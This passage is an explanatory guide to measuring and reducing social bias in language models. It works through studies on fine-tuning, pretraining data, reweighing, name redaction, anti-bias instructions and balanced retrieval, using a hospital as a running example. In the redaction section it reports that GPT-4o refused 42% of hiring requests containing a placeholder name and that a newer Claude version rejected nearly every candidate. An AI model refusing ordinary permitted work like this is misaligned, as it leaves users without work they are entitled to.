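Salman and colleagues explain the persistence with a simple model, which multiplies each feature of an input by a weight and adds up the results. Suppose the hospital used such a model to estimate how likely a letter is to be urgent. The model adds 1.2 to the score if the letter mentions chest pain and subtracts 0.8 if the patient is a woman. A standard formula turns the score into a probability, which is 77% for a man with chest pain and 60% for a woman with chest pain.

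After each training example, every weight changes by

change = learning rate × (correct answer − prediction) × feature

A feature is 1 if it is present in the letter and 0 if it is absent. If the hospital fine-tunes only on letters about men, the feature "woman" is always 0, so the change to its weight is always 0. The model keeps subtracting 0.8 for women, no matter how many letters it is fine-tuned on or how accurate their labels are.

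Suppose the hospital adds an urgent letter about a woman with chest pain. With a learning rate of 0.5, both weights rise by 0.5 × (1 − 0.6) × 1 = 0.2. The penalty for women shrinks from 0.8 to 0.6, but the higher weight for chest pain also raises scores for men with chest pain. To correct the penalty itself, the hospital needs letters about men and women with the same symptoms and the same correct urgency.

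A language model has billions of weights and no single one for "woman", so training on letters about men can also affect how it treats women. Clean data may still fail to correct a bias, because data that merely leaves the bias out gives training nothing to correct. Freezing the earlier layers is another obstacle, because the last layer can only recombine the features they produce. Buyers should consider this when choosing a cheap fine-tuning method that changes only a small part of the model.

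### Word associations in text classifiers

In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) attribute more of the bias in language models to the fine-tuning data. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, to predict people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies with the pronouns removed. They also trained it to recognise toxic comments on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

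In one study, researchers changed a model's existing biases before fine-tuning by removing gender associations from its word representations, adding random noise, or skipping pretraining altogether. These changes had surprisingly little effect on the finished classifiers. However strong the debiasing, the classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to recognise a surgeon whose biography had used "he" as one whose biography had used "she".

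The composition of the fine-tuning data predicted these gaps much better than the pretrained model's bias did. When the share of women's biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's success rate for women relative to men was 6.5% higher. A large reduction in the pretrained model's bias was associated with a change of only 0.5%.

Balancing its letters may not be enough for the hospital to correct the bias. Steed and colleagues removed biographies until each occupation had equal numbers of men and women, and this hardly changed the bias. The counts had predicted the bias but were not its direct cause, since other words in the biographies still differed between men and women.

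Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, found the same with BERT, a similar model. Balancing the biographies did not help. They then deleted from the data the 75 words that BERT represented as most similar to "he" or "she", which reduced the bias for every occupation.

Deleting words worked less well for toxic comments. After the researchers removed terms such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data, the pretrained model remained biased against comments that used them. It even labelled "gay" as toxic when it appeared alone. Baksi and colleagues suggest BERT had learned this from insults on the web. As in the hospital's simple model, a word that never appears in the fine-tuning data can keep its old association.

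Some corrections made before the final fine-tuning survive it. In *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020), researchers fine-tuned models to reduce bias on one or more tasks, then fine-tuned them again on a new task without trying to reduce bias. According to Steed and colleagues, the first step helped reduce bias in the new task. A supplier's debiasing may therefore survive a buyer's fine-tuning, but the buyer has to check whether it did.

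### Eighty curated answers

These classifiers chose from a fixed list of labels. Solaiman and Dennison (2021), in *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets*, tried to change what a model writes. Working at OpenAI, they first wrote down the positions they wanted GPT-3 to take on sensitive topics. A professional writer then answered 80 questions in 40 to 340 words each. Seventy questions covered broad subjects, such as why San Francisco doesn't build more housing. The other ten targeted topics the model had handled badly, such as what makes a person beautiful.

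Solaiman and Dennison fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 with 125 million to 175 billion parameters on these answers. As a control, they fine-tuned other copies on 100 passages from books and Wikipedia. Human raters, who did not know which model had written each answer, judged how well it matched the intended position. The curated data improved the ratings in every category, most of all for the largest models. It also lowered an automatic toxicity score. The control data lowered that score too, but by less, so part of the improvement came from training on well-written text of any kind. On most tests of general ability, the largest model stayed within one percentage point of its original accuracy.

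These results are impressive for so little text, but the test questions had the same format as the training data and came from the same sensitive categories. Results were more mixed when the models completed open sentences. The researchers collected 800 completions of each prompt and identified the most common descriptive word. For Muslims, the largest original model's word was "Brotherhood", apparently from the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. After fine-tuning it was "Heterosexual", which Solaiman and Dennison describe as a different bias. Some smaller fine-tuned models still produced "Terrorism".

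GPT-3 is outdated, but fine-tuning on curated data still appeals to buyers because a hospital, for example, could write 80 example answers in a few weeks. The hospital should expect the clearest improvement on questions similar to the ones it answered, and should check for new biases on other topics.

### Tracing biases to pretraining

Newer studies track biases through the stages of training. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky fine-tuned each of two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on its own instruction data and, separately, on the other's. They repeated each combination with three random seeds, producing twelve models.

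They measured 32 cognitive biases in every model. One is the framing effect, in which a treatment seems better if its description gives a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate. Each score compares the model's answers to matched prompts with and without a feature that triggers the bias. If instruction data creates these biases, models fine-tuned on the same instruction data should have similar scores, and if pretraining creates them, models with the same base should.

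The base model mattered more than the instruction data. The researchers scored each way of grouping the models from −1 to 1, with higher scores when models resembled their own group more than the other group. Grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028, and at random 0.014. They found the same pattern in publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral.

Even 0.104 is low, so models built on the same base still differed considerably. OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture as well as corpus, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the corpus. Comparing Llama 2 and Mistral controls for size, because both have 7 billion parameters, but it doesn't isolate the corpus either.

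In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (November 2026), Yahia, Zhou and colleagues tested over 780 saved versions of open models on sentence pairs from CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet to find when social stereotypes first appear. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply during the first 6.82% of pretraining, roughly when the model's general language skills began to level off. The preference then stayed fairly stable through the rest of pretraining and all of post-training.

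To connect these preferences to the corpus, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures whether two words appear together more often than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b together) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Suppose "women" appears in 4% of passages and "emotional" in 1%. If the words were unrelated, they would appear together in 0.04% of passages. If they actually appear together in 0.08%, their pointwise mutual information (PMI) is log 2, or about 0.69. If "women" and "rational" appear together half as often as expected by chance, their PMI is −0.69. The difference between the two, about 1.39, measures the strength of the stereotype in the corpus.

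Yahia and colleagues then checked whether the models preferred the stereotype more strongly in sentence pairs where this difference was larger, adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. They found no relationship at the start of training, but a consistently positive one from step 2,000. This suggests that models pick up stereotypes while learning which words go together, although they did not confirm it by changing the word counts and retraining a model.

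Post-training made only modest changes. The average preference for stereotypes about professions rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. The researchers also copied internal signals between the base models and their post-trained versions, in both directions. The copied signals restored a stereotyped preference about as well as the model's own did, so post-training seems to have left the underlying representation largely intact.

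Yahia and colleagues conclude that effective debiasing has to happen during pretraining, but their evidence doesn't establish this. They studied suppliers' general post-training and did not fine-tune any model on data designed to contradict the stereotypes. Their results do show that such biases usually survive normal post-training, which gives buyers good reason not to assume that a supplier has removed them.

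### Biases that change in post-training

Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, found nearly the opposite for opinions about countries. They gave seven pairs of base and post-trained models invented disputes between two countries, such as one in which a country shoots down a military aircraft that entered its airspace. The models had to choose which country had acted more justifiably and, separately, which had acted less justifiably. The researchers reversed the order of the countries to cancel any preference for the first answer. They based their main results on the 31 of 79 scenarios in which the answers to the two questions were usually consistent.

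They report each preference in log-odds, the logarithm of one answer's probability divided by the other's. Zero means no preference, and positive numbers here favour China. These are the results for the four Chinese models with English prompts:

| Model | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.15 | +2.91 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | −0.25 | +0.17 |
| Yi 1.5 9B | −0.47 | −0.72 |
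| GLM 4 9B | −1.47 | −0.10 |

Qwen's base model had no significant preference, but its post-trained version favoured China by about 18 to 1. All three Western models moved against China, by 0.72 to 2.04. Six of the seven models moved in the direction one might expect from their developer's location.

The general pattern is less certain than the result for Qwen. If each model were equally likely to move either way, a split at least as uneven as six to one would occur 12.5% of the time. A test that also uses the size of each shift gives a p-value of 0.032. GLM's base model behaved so differently from the others that Bladon and Bent suspect it had already received some instruction training. Mistral's base model gave the two permitted answers a combined probability of 0.04%, so its score is weak evidence of its preferences.

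The paper's title also overstates the case, because post-training uses data too. The experiment can't show whether Qwen's preference came from human raters, company policy, or example answers that another model wrote.

Gender bias can change in one respect and persist in another. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) tested the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 after each stage of training. In one experiment, they collected 9,600 stories about people in 15 occupations without stating the person's sex. Another model then inferred the sex from each story.

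The odds that a character was a woman were 2.31 times as high as in the base model after training on example conversations, 2.77 times after preference training and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. If a base model made half its characters women, multiplying the odds by 3.14 would raise the share to 76%, but if it made 2% of its carpenters women, that share would rise to only 6%. Occupational stereotypes persisted, and across all the versions, the odds of a female character were more than a thousand times higher for secretaries than for carpenters.

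Some of the first increase may come from the prompts, because the base model continued a first-person description, whereas the later versions were told to write about someone. The later versions were all given the same kind of prompt, but the confidence intervals for their three results overlap heavily, so it is unclear how much the last two stages added.

Gadhia and colleagues also searched the example conversations for a cause of the shift. Female words were 7.7% more common than male ones, which is too small a difference to explain it, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men. A buyer who had only counted words in that dataset would probably have predicted a shift in the wrong direction.

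### How far the findings conflict

Two of these studies tested Qwen 2.5. Post-training increased the 1.5-billion-parameter version's preference for stereotypes about professions by only 9.7%, but shifted the 7-billion-parameter version's preference for China from roughly neutral to 18 to 1. The models differ in size, but the results suggest that post-training by the same company can leave one bias almost unchanged while creating or revealing another.

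The studies also used different measures. Yahia and colleagues compared the probabilities of whole sentences, which works equally well on base models and assistants. Bladon and Bent asked for a judgment, and post-training specifically teaches models how to answer questions. Gadhia and colleagues looked at written stories. A model could keep the same word associations through post-training and still give very different answers when asked for its opinion.

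A neutral result from a base model is also hard to interpret. Itzhak and colleagues found almost no bias in the base versions of OLMo and T5 on some tests. On a test of whether a conclusion's plausibility affects judgments of valid arguments, OLMo's score went from 0.04 to −0.32 after fine-tuning, and T5's went from −0.03 to 0.50. When the researchers swapped the instruction data, most models still moved in the direction typical of their base. They infer that the base models already had a bias that became visible only after fine-tuning.

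Qwen's preference for China could be another latent bias, which Bladon and Bent acknowledge they can't rule out. A similar swap would help settle the question. If researchers trained Qwen's base model on Olmo's public post-training data and it still came to favour China, pretraining would be the likelier source of the preference. If it stayed neutral, the likelier source would be Alibaba's own post-training.

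The evidence so far suggests that how well fine-tuning corrects a bias depends on the type of bias. Associations that run through much of the corpus, such as those between jobs and sexes, form early and tend to persist through later training. The opinions a model expresses when asked seem easier to change. The studies that compare training stages used models with at most 13 billion parameters, and the largest models on the market may behave differently.

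### Overt and covert prejudice

A model can pass a direct test of prejudice and fail an indirect one if later training changes its answers more easily than its associations. Hofmann and colleagues reported such results in 2024 in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave models text in African American English and in standard American English, without mentioning race, and asked for judgments about the writers. The models associated African American English with less prestigious jobs, even when they described Black people favourably in answer to direct questions. Training on human preferences did not remove this prejudice and could widen the gap between the models' direct and indirect answers.

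Those models are now old, but Gadhia and colleagues cite the paper together with newer work, including a 2025 paper by Barnhart and colleagues, as evidence that post-training changes how models express bias without resolving the underlying associations. They also found that female characters became much more common in Olmo 3's output after post-training, while the ranking of occupations changed little. A similar pattern appears outside social bias, where fine-tuning usually corrected the year that models stated but seldom the year their verb tenses implied.

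In their second experiment, the prompt stated the person's sex. Post-training made the content of stories about men considerably more varied. For stories about women, the increase was much smaller after the first stage and no longer significant after the later ones. Counting male and female characters would not reveal this difference.

The hospital can test for overt bias with a letter that includes a woman's name, but it may get a different result with one that quotes a patient's own words in dialect, or mentions only a job and a spouse. If staff write fine-tuning examples that always state the patient's sex, the model may learn to treat "Mr" and "Mrs" alike without changing how it responds to subtler cues. Baksi and colleagues' 75 words show how many such cues ordinary text can contain.

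### Rebalancing an opinion

A buyer might hope that a balanced dataset will make a model balanced. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested this with survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, usually give different answers. They trained three open base models on eleven mixtures, from 0% to 100% of one group's answers, and calculated

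agreement = answers matching group 1 / (answers matching group 1 + answers matching group 2)

A model that matched Democrats on 90 questions and Republicans on 60 would have an agreement score of 90 / 150 = 0.6. On questions covered in training, the models exaggerated the imbalance in their data, so a mixture with 70% Democratic answers, for example, would produce a score above 0.7. The models also shifted on questions the training had not covered, but by less. They exaggerated less when they wrote out their reasoning before answering.

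Liu and colleagues then tried to correct versions of Llama 3.1 8B whose agreement with Democrats ranged from 0.00 to 0.99. The result depended on the training method.

- Further training on example answers worked for every version, with a mixture that was 40% to 60% Democratic.
- Preference training left most versions close to where they started if the data was balanced. The most extreme versions needed data in which the opposing side had a clear majority.
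- Reinforcement learning could not restore balance in some versions with any mixture.

This is good news for most buyers, who usually fine-tune on example answers. It also makes Bladon and Bent's interpretation more plausible, because a short period of training was enough to make a model's answers strongly opinionated in either direction. But these models chose from a fixed list of survey answers, and their training covered reworded versions of many of the test questions, whereas a hospital can't cover every kind of letter in its training data.

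A corrected model may also be less stable than its score suggests. Liu and colleagues compared two groups of models that favoured Democrats after two stages of training. After the first stage, one group had already favoured Democrats and the other had favoured Republicans. When the researchers partly reversed the weight changes from the second stage, 1% of Democratic answers switched to Republican in the always-Democratic group and 59% in the formerly Republican group. Further training on Republican answers switched 26% in the always-Democratic group and 37% in the other. A later update could therefore bring back a bias that the hospital thought it had removed.

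### Curated data written by another model

Writing thousands of good examples is expensive, so a buyer may ask a stronger model to write or label them. The most obvious risk is biased labels. If the stronger model underrates heart attacks in women, it will mark letters about these patients as less urgent, and the hospital's model will learn to do the same. Staff could find this by checking a sample of the labels.

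Liu and colleagues found a risk that is harder to check for. They had versions of Llama 3.1 8B with opposite preferences each answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary collections, which tested common sense, academic knowledge and school mathematics. None of the collections contained explicit questions about opinions. Liu and colleagues then fine-tuned smaller models on the answers.

The smaller models still moved apart in the direction of their teachers' preferences. This happened with all three collections and, on average, for all three smaller models, two of which came from different families than the teacher. The effect also appeared on survey questions that the teachers had not seen in training. A reviewer looking for slanted statements in the mathematics answers would presumably have found none.

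The teachers' preferences were deliberately strengthened in this experiment, so an ordinary assistant might pass its preferences on less strongly. The size of the effect also varied with the teacher's training, the questions and the smaller model. Still, the hospital should not assume that data on a neutral subject is itself neutral. It should record which model wrote each example, test that model for the biases it cares about, and have staff write or label a comparison set if it can afford to.

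### What to measure before and after fine-tuning

The hospital should run the same paired-prompt tests before and after fine-tuning, and keep the test letters out of the training data. It also needs a control, as Solaiman and Dennison had, because any fine-tuning on good referral letters may change the gap. The control should use the same number of letters and the same training settings, but no special effort to balance men and women.

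Suppose the hospital measures how much more often the model rates a man's letter as urgent than an otherwise identical letter about a woman. It uses one set of letters that state the patient's sex and another that only implies it, through details such as a job or a spouse. These figures are invented:

| Version of the model | Sex stated | Sex implied |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 8 points | 7 points |
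| After fine-tuning on ordinary letters | 5 points | 6 points |
| After fine-tuning on balanced letters | 2 points | 6 points |

The gap fell by 6 points when sex was stated, but fine-tuning on ordinary letters would have achieved half of that. Balancing the letters did not reduce the gap any more than ordinary letters did when sex was only implied. A hospital that tested only names and titles would therefore have thought the problem was almost solved.

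One fine-tuning run is not enough to establish such differences. Itzhak and colleagues found that, with the same data, some biases were close to zero with one random seed and much larger with another. The hospital should train each version at least three times and report the range as well as the average.

The hospital should also measure accuracy separately for men and women, because a model that rates every letter as urgent has no gap between the sexes but is useless for triage. Tests on conditions that the fine-tuning letters did not cover would show whether the correction extends beyond familiar cases. Tests on age, ethnicity and other attributes could reveal new biases like those in GPT-3. If the model also writes summaries, the hospital should compare those too, because a model can rank letters fairly and still describe patients unfairly.

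If the hospital also tests the base model, a neutral result does not prove that the bias was absent. The hospital should repeat the full set of tests whenever it fine-tunes the model again, even for an unrelated purpose such as formatting.

In the invented example, more letters with women's names would probably not close the remaining 6-point gap. The hospital should first change details in the letters one at a time to find out which ones the model is responding to. It can then add letters in which those details appear equally often in urgent and non-urgent cases.

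## Removing bias from training data and prompts

Only the supplier can change the pretraining corpus, and repeating pretraining for one customer would cost far too much. A buyer can change its own fine-tuning data, the prompts it sends and the documents it adds to them. Improving the corpus may keep a model from learning an association at all, while a prompt can only leave out the detail that triggers the association or instruct the model to disregard it.

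### Reweighing

Reweighing, a method from Kamiran and Calders, works on labelled records, such as a hospital's past job applications and their results. It leaves the records and labels as they are but makes some records count for more in training. The weight compares how common a combination of group and outcome would be if the two were unrelated with how common it actually is. Following *ABCinML* (2022), the formula is:

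weight = P(group) × P(outcome) / P(group and outcome)

Suppose the hospital has 100 past applications, 60 from men and 40 from women. It interviewed 40 of the men (67%) and 10 of the women (25%).

| Records | Number | Weight | Number × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, interview | 40 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.4 = 0.75 | 30 |
| Men, no interview | 20 | 0.6 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 1.5 | 30 |
| Women, interview | 10 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.1 = 2.0 | 20 |
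| Women, no interview | 30 | 0.4 × 0.5 / 0.3 ≈ 0.67 | 20 |

After weighting, both groups have an interview rate of 50%. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) points out that the method is useful only if the model's training can use the weights. If a fine-tuning service doesn't accept weights, the hospital can get a similar effect by randomly sampling records in proportion to their weights.

The survey *Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that reweighing can preserve more accuracy than changing labels or leaving out the sensitive attribute, but advises checking that the resulting model is stable. Stability is a concern in the example because ten interviewed women now carry half the weight of all the women's records, so one wrong label among them has twice the effect. A standard formula for effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares, gives 40² / 53.3 =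 30, so the 40 women's records are worth only about 30 equally weighted ones. The weights can also affect overall performance, as *Reweighting is not Harmless* (2026) notes, so the hospital should measure accuracy as well as the gap.

Reweighing also assumes that the two groups should have equal rates. That is reasonable if managers overlooked good female applicants. It would be dangerous for referral letters about chest pain if emergencies really were twice as common among the men, because the model would learn that the risks were equal. Steed and colleagues' experiment with balanced biographies also showed that equal rates may not be enough.

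### Counterfactual augmentation

Counterfactual augmentation adds a copy of each text with the attribute swapped, so a dataset containing "he is a surgeon" would also contain "she is a surgeon". For referral letters, this would produce the matched pairs the hospital needs to correct a learned penalty for women.

Testing this on a whole corpus means training a model from scratch. In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) reduced the computation required by using small models that learn from about 100 million words of children's books, subtitles, Wikipedia and similar text. Each run took about 30 processor-hours, compared with more than 500 for BERT. They added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, enlarging the corpus by about 59%. The model learned some aspects of language more slowly but nearly caught up, and its average bias score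 on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet was clearly lower.

A control added the same number of randomly chosen duplicate sentences. This lowered performance as much as the swaps did but reduced bias only a little, so most of the reduction in bias came from the swaps. A variant in which a language model rewrote references to race and gender at random reduced bias further and slightly improved performance.

A buyer could use the method in further training. When Trhlik and colleagues continued training BERT and two smaller models on a balanced sample of Wikipedia, bias scores fell in all three, more for gender than for race, but performance also dropped somewhat.

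These are all small models that fill in missing words, and scores on the two benchmarks poorly predict behaviour in real tasks. Trhlik and colleagues report a correlation of 0.98 between how BERT and their cheapest model respond to debiasing methods. But they tried only about eight methods, and their statistic is the correlation for whichever combination of scores matches best, so it would tend to be high even by chance. They recommend using the small models to find promising methods and then confirming the results on larger ones.

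Swapping words can also produce nonsense. A program that works from a word list will write about men who are 30 weeks pregnant and women with prostate cancer. It will turn a true sentence about women being denied the vote in 1900 into a false one about men. German needs more than a word list, because articles, adjectives and job titles change with the person's sex.

Errors in the labels are harder to spot. A haemoglobin level of 12.5 grams per decilitre is normal for a woman who isn't pregnant but counts as mild anaemia in a man. If the hospital changes the patient from a woman to a man in a letter reporting this level and keeps the label "normal", it trains the model on a wrong label. A doctor should first set aside the letters in which sex changes the correct answer, then check a sample of the remaining swaps.

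### Filtering and its side effects

Suppliers often filter out toxic text, and some evidence suggests that this reduces bias. Classifiers marked 3.39% of the sentences in Trhlik and colleagues' corpus as toxic or hateful. Deleting these sentences reduced bias substantially but slightly harmed performance. Deleting an equal number of other sentences harmed performance by the same amount but did not reduce bias as much.

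The researchers also had Llama 3.3 70B rewrite the toxic sentences instead, which preserved nearly all the text. Performance improved slightly, but bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest that the rewriting may have brought Llama's own style and biases into the corpus.

Deletion is risky because the classifier may flag the wrong text. Dodge and colleagues audited C4 in 2021 and found that its list of banned words had disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, including text written in African American English or mentioning sexual orientation. Classifiers can make the same mistake without a list. A filter built on Baksi and colleagues' BERT model, which treated "gay" as toxic, could discard a support group's website as well as insults.

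Quality filters can have a similar effect if they learn to favor formal, standard English. The resulting model would be trained on less of the language that some patients use, and on less text about subjects such as abuse, addiction and sexual health.

### Twenty-five data recipes

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* follows bias through the stages of training and also tests more broadly what changing a corpus achieves. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that had the same training budget but different pretraining data. They scored the models on two benchmarks, both of which have a neutral score of 50%.

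Removing Reddit from Dolma 1.7, an open corpus, moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both benchmarks. The race scores rose on one benchmark and fell on the other. Removing FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers, lowered the overall CrowS-Pairs score but raised the score for stereotypes about physical appearance.

Five of the models used different mixtures of Dolma 1.7 and another web corpus, DCLM-Baseline:

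| Share from DCLM-Baseline | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.2% | 61.0% |
| 25% | 57.7% | 61.8% |
| 50% | 58.6% | 61.4% |
| 75% | 58.6% | 63.5% |
| 100% | 59.2% | 61.9% |

The StereoSet score moves up and down with no steady trend. The CrowS-Pairs score never falls as the share of DCLM-Baseline grows, but the 95% confidence intervals for the two pure corpora overlap.

The effects of quality filtering were just as unpredictable. Keeping only the 10% of documents that one classifier scored highest raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 for another. The StereoSet score rose for both.

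Many of these differences could be due to chance, because the comparison used only one training run per recipe. When Yahia and colleagues tested ten smaller models that differed only in their random seed, overall scores spanned 3.9 points on CrowS-Pairs and 2.9 on StereoSet, compared with 7.8 and 4.3 across the 25 recipes.

The best CrowS-Pairs score, 52.0%, came from training on the 3% of DCLM-Baseline that a classifier for educational text had kept. That is 7.2 points below the score for the unfiltered corpus, a larger difference than between any two of the ten seeds. On StereoSet, the same filter lowered the score by only 2 points. An overall CrowS-Pairs score near 50% can also result from biases in opposite directions that offset each other. Across all the recipes, the models rated the stereotyped sentence as more likely in 75% of pairs about disability but only 43% of pairs about sexual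 orientation.

A buyer can learn little about the bias of a finished model from a supplier's statement that it removed Reddit data or filtered for quality. Test results for the groups the buyer cares about would be more useful.

### Removing names from prompts

A buyer that can't change the training corpus can still redact details such as names from its prompts. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), five models scored 60 Japanese-format résumés from 1 to 10, in versions that differed only in the applicant's first name. On average, women scored 0.16 points higher than men with the same résumé. Automatically redacting the names removed nearly all of the gap.

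That result was almost guaranteed, because the two versions differed only in the name, and the prompts were identical once the software had replaced it with a placeholder. The experiment shows that the software found every Japanese name, but it doesn't show that redaction would work as well on real applications.

GPT-4o, now an old model, refused 42% of the requests that contained the placeholder, apparently because of its safety training or filters. A hospital should check how often its model refuses requests before and after it starts redacting names.

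Redaction suits hiring better than triage because a doctor needs to know a patient's age and sex. A hospital can remove the name from a referral letter, but not every sign of the patient's sex. Employers and hospitals should both keep the removed details in a separate file, because they will need them to compare the model's decisions about different groups later.

### Proxies that survive redaction

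A proxy is a detail that reveals an attribute without naming it. A postcode can indicate ethnicity or income, a school can indicate religion or sex, and dialect can indicate ethnicity or where someone grew up. Several weak proxies can together be strong evidence of an attribute. Suppose four details each appear in 60% of women's applications and 40% of men's, and equal numbers of women and men apply. An applicant with one of these details is only 60% likely to be a woman. If the details are independent within each sex, the odds that an applicant with all four is a woman are (60/40)⁴, or about 5 to 1, a probability of about 84%.

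Redacting names from résumés can leave much of the bias in place. In the experiment by Keita and colleagues, the name, title and pronouns accounted for a third to three-fifths of the salary gap in the cases where their effect was detectable. Descriptive words such as "decisive" and "empathetic", which redacting names would not remove, accounted for the rest.

In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on anonymised résumés for jobs in Singapore. They made 40 versions of each of 100 résumés, varying only the languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies to suggest one of four ethnic groups and one of two sexes. The models could infer both attributes with high accuracy. They could identify ethnicity from languages alone, and inferred sex mainly from activities, volunteering and hobbies.

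These details also affected decisions. When models compared a résumé containing them with one that lacked them, the most favoured group's win rate was on average 6.5 percentage points higher than the least favoured group's. Résumés suggesting Chinese men ranked highest most often, and those suggesting Indian and Malay applicants tended to rank lowest. Some hobbies might be relevant to a job, but when Tan and colleagues varied only the stated language, the Chinese version still won most often in all four models they tested. They deliberately chose strongly stereotyped details, so the gap between real applicants may be smaller.

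German text can contain further cues to a person's sex. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) had several models write German résumés from 30 anonymous profiles, each combined with 40 different names. They then deleted the names and personal details, converted gendered job titles to a common form and trained a simple classifier to predict the sex suggested by the original name. The classifier was right 83% of the time for GPT-4o mini, 88% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 67% for Qwen 3 8B, compared with 50% for random guessing. It could barely tell whether the original name was Turkish or German.

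The main clue to a person's sex was the neutral word "Fachkraft" (specialist), which the models used more often for women. For men, GPT-4o mini tended to use a form of "Fachmann" and Gemini used "Profi". A person reading one résumé would be unlikely to notice the pattern. Leininger and colleagues point out that recovering someone's sex from a text doesn't prove that an employer's model would discriminate. Still, if the hospital uses one model to summarise applications and another to rank them, it should remove names before the summary, because the first model's choice of words can otherwise reveal the applicant's sex.

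The hospital can run the same kind of check on its own redacted texts, using a classifier that tries to predict the removed attribute. High accuracy means that proxies remain. The hospital would need a paired test that changes the proxies, such as the school or the postcode, to find out whether they matter. It can delete proxies that have no bearing on the job, but a language or a qualification may be a legitimate reason to prefer someone.

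### Instructions to ignore an attribute

Telling a model to ignore sex or race takes one sentence and leaves the rest of the prompt intact. In the Japanese experiment, Hoffstedde and colleagues told the models to disregard the applicant's name and sex and not to infer sex from the name. The average gap fell from 0.16 to 0.14 points, which was not a statistically significant change. They tested only one wording, so another might work better.

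*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four versions of an anti-bias instruction, from a brief reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. With short, simple prompts, these instructions kept the gaps close to zero, as earlier researchers had found. The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With the same instructions, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash now showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 percentage points in interview rates. For Mistral Small 24B, the gap grew from 2 to 11 points.

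Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the gap in that setting, but the gap returned when the models were told to accept only the top 10% of candidates. (One of the three models in that test was an older version of Claude, because the newer version rejected almost everyone.) Tan and colleagues also found that asking for a short explanation helped some models and made others worse.

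Karvonen and Marks found gaps that consistently favoured Black and female candidates. They suspected that language about diversity on Meta's careers page was responsible, but removing it left the gaps about the same size. When they changed the university on anonymised résumés, the models favoured candidates linked to historically Black universities. An instruction to ignore race is harder to follow, or to check, when the résumé does not state the candidate's race.

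A remedy designed for an older model may also be wrong for a newer one, because the bias can run in the opposite direction. Gao and colleagues found that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 percentage points, while ten of the twelve newer models they tested for sex bias favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Telling a model to take extra care not to undervalue women might have helped with GPT-3.5-turbo but would probably increase the bias in those ten. The same is true of extra weights or examples for one group. The hospital should first measure the gap in its own model, then test any instruction inside the full prompt that staff will use.

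### Balanced retrieval

Retrieval can introduce a slant or reduce one, depending on which documents the system selects. Suppose the hospital's collection holds 20 good trials of a heart drug, of which 16 found a benefit and 4 did not. If the search returns five trials and its ranking has nothing to do with their results, all five will be favourable about 28% of the time:

(16 × 15 × 14 × 13 × 12) / (20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16) ≈ 0.28

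A leading question, such as "Why does this drug work?", could make retrieval more likely to select only favourable reports, because it shares more words with them. Balanced retrieval counters this by searching separately for each finding or position and reserving places for each. The hospital could reserve four places for favourable trials and one for an unfavourable trial, to match the balance of evidence in its collection.

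Equal places would introduce bias here by making a treatment with mostly favourable results look evenly disputed. For a political question, though, a buyer might well want the main positions to have equal space. The hospital has to choose the standard before it sets the quota, and someone has to label the documents accurately. Quotas also can't correct for unpublished trials.

To test the effect, the hospital can ask the model each question twice, once with the ordinary selection of documents and once with the balanced one, keeping the rest of the prompt the same. Doctors can then compare the answers without knowing which selection produced them. The hospital should also repeat the test with the documents in reverse order, in case the model gives more weight to those at the beginning or end.

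## Removing bias from the model itself

Redacting a prompt removes some clues to a person's sex or ethnicity but leaves others. Methods that work on the model itself aim to change how it responds to such clues wherever they appear. Some change the weights, while others change only the activations, the numbers each layer calculates as the model processes a text.

| Method | What it changes | What the buyer needs |
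|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Weights | The weights, computing power for training, and texts labelled with the attribute |
| Preference training | Weights | The weights, or a fine-tuning service that accepts pairs of answers |
| Editing and pruning | A small part of the weights | The weights and pairs of example sentences |
| Linear erasure and steering | Activations, each time the model runs | The weights, its own software for running the model, and labelled texts |

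A hospital that can access its model only through an interface can use just one method in the table, preference training, and only if the supplier offers it.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training sets a second model against the first. To train a triage model this way, a developer would:

1. have the main model read a letter and predict its urgency;
2. give the main model's activations to a small classifier, the adversary, which predicts the patient's sex;
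3. adjust the adversary to predict sex more accurately;
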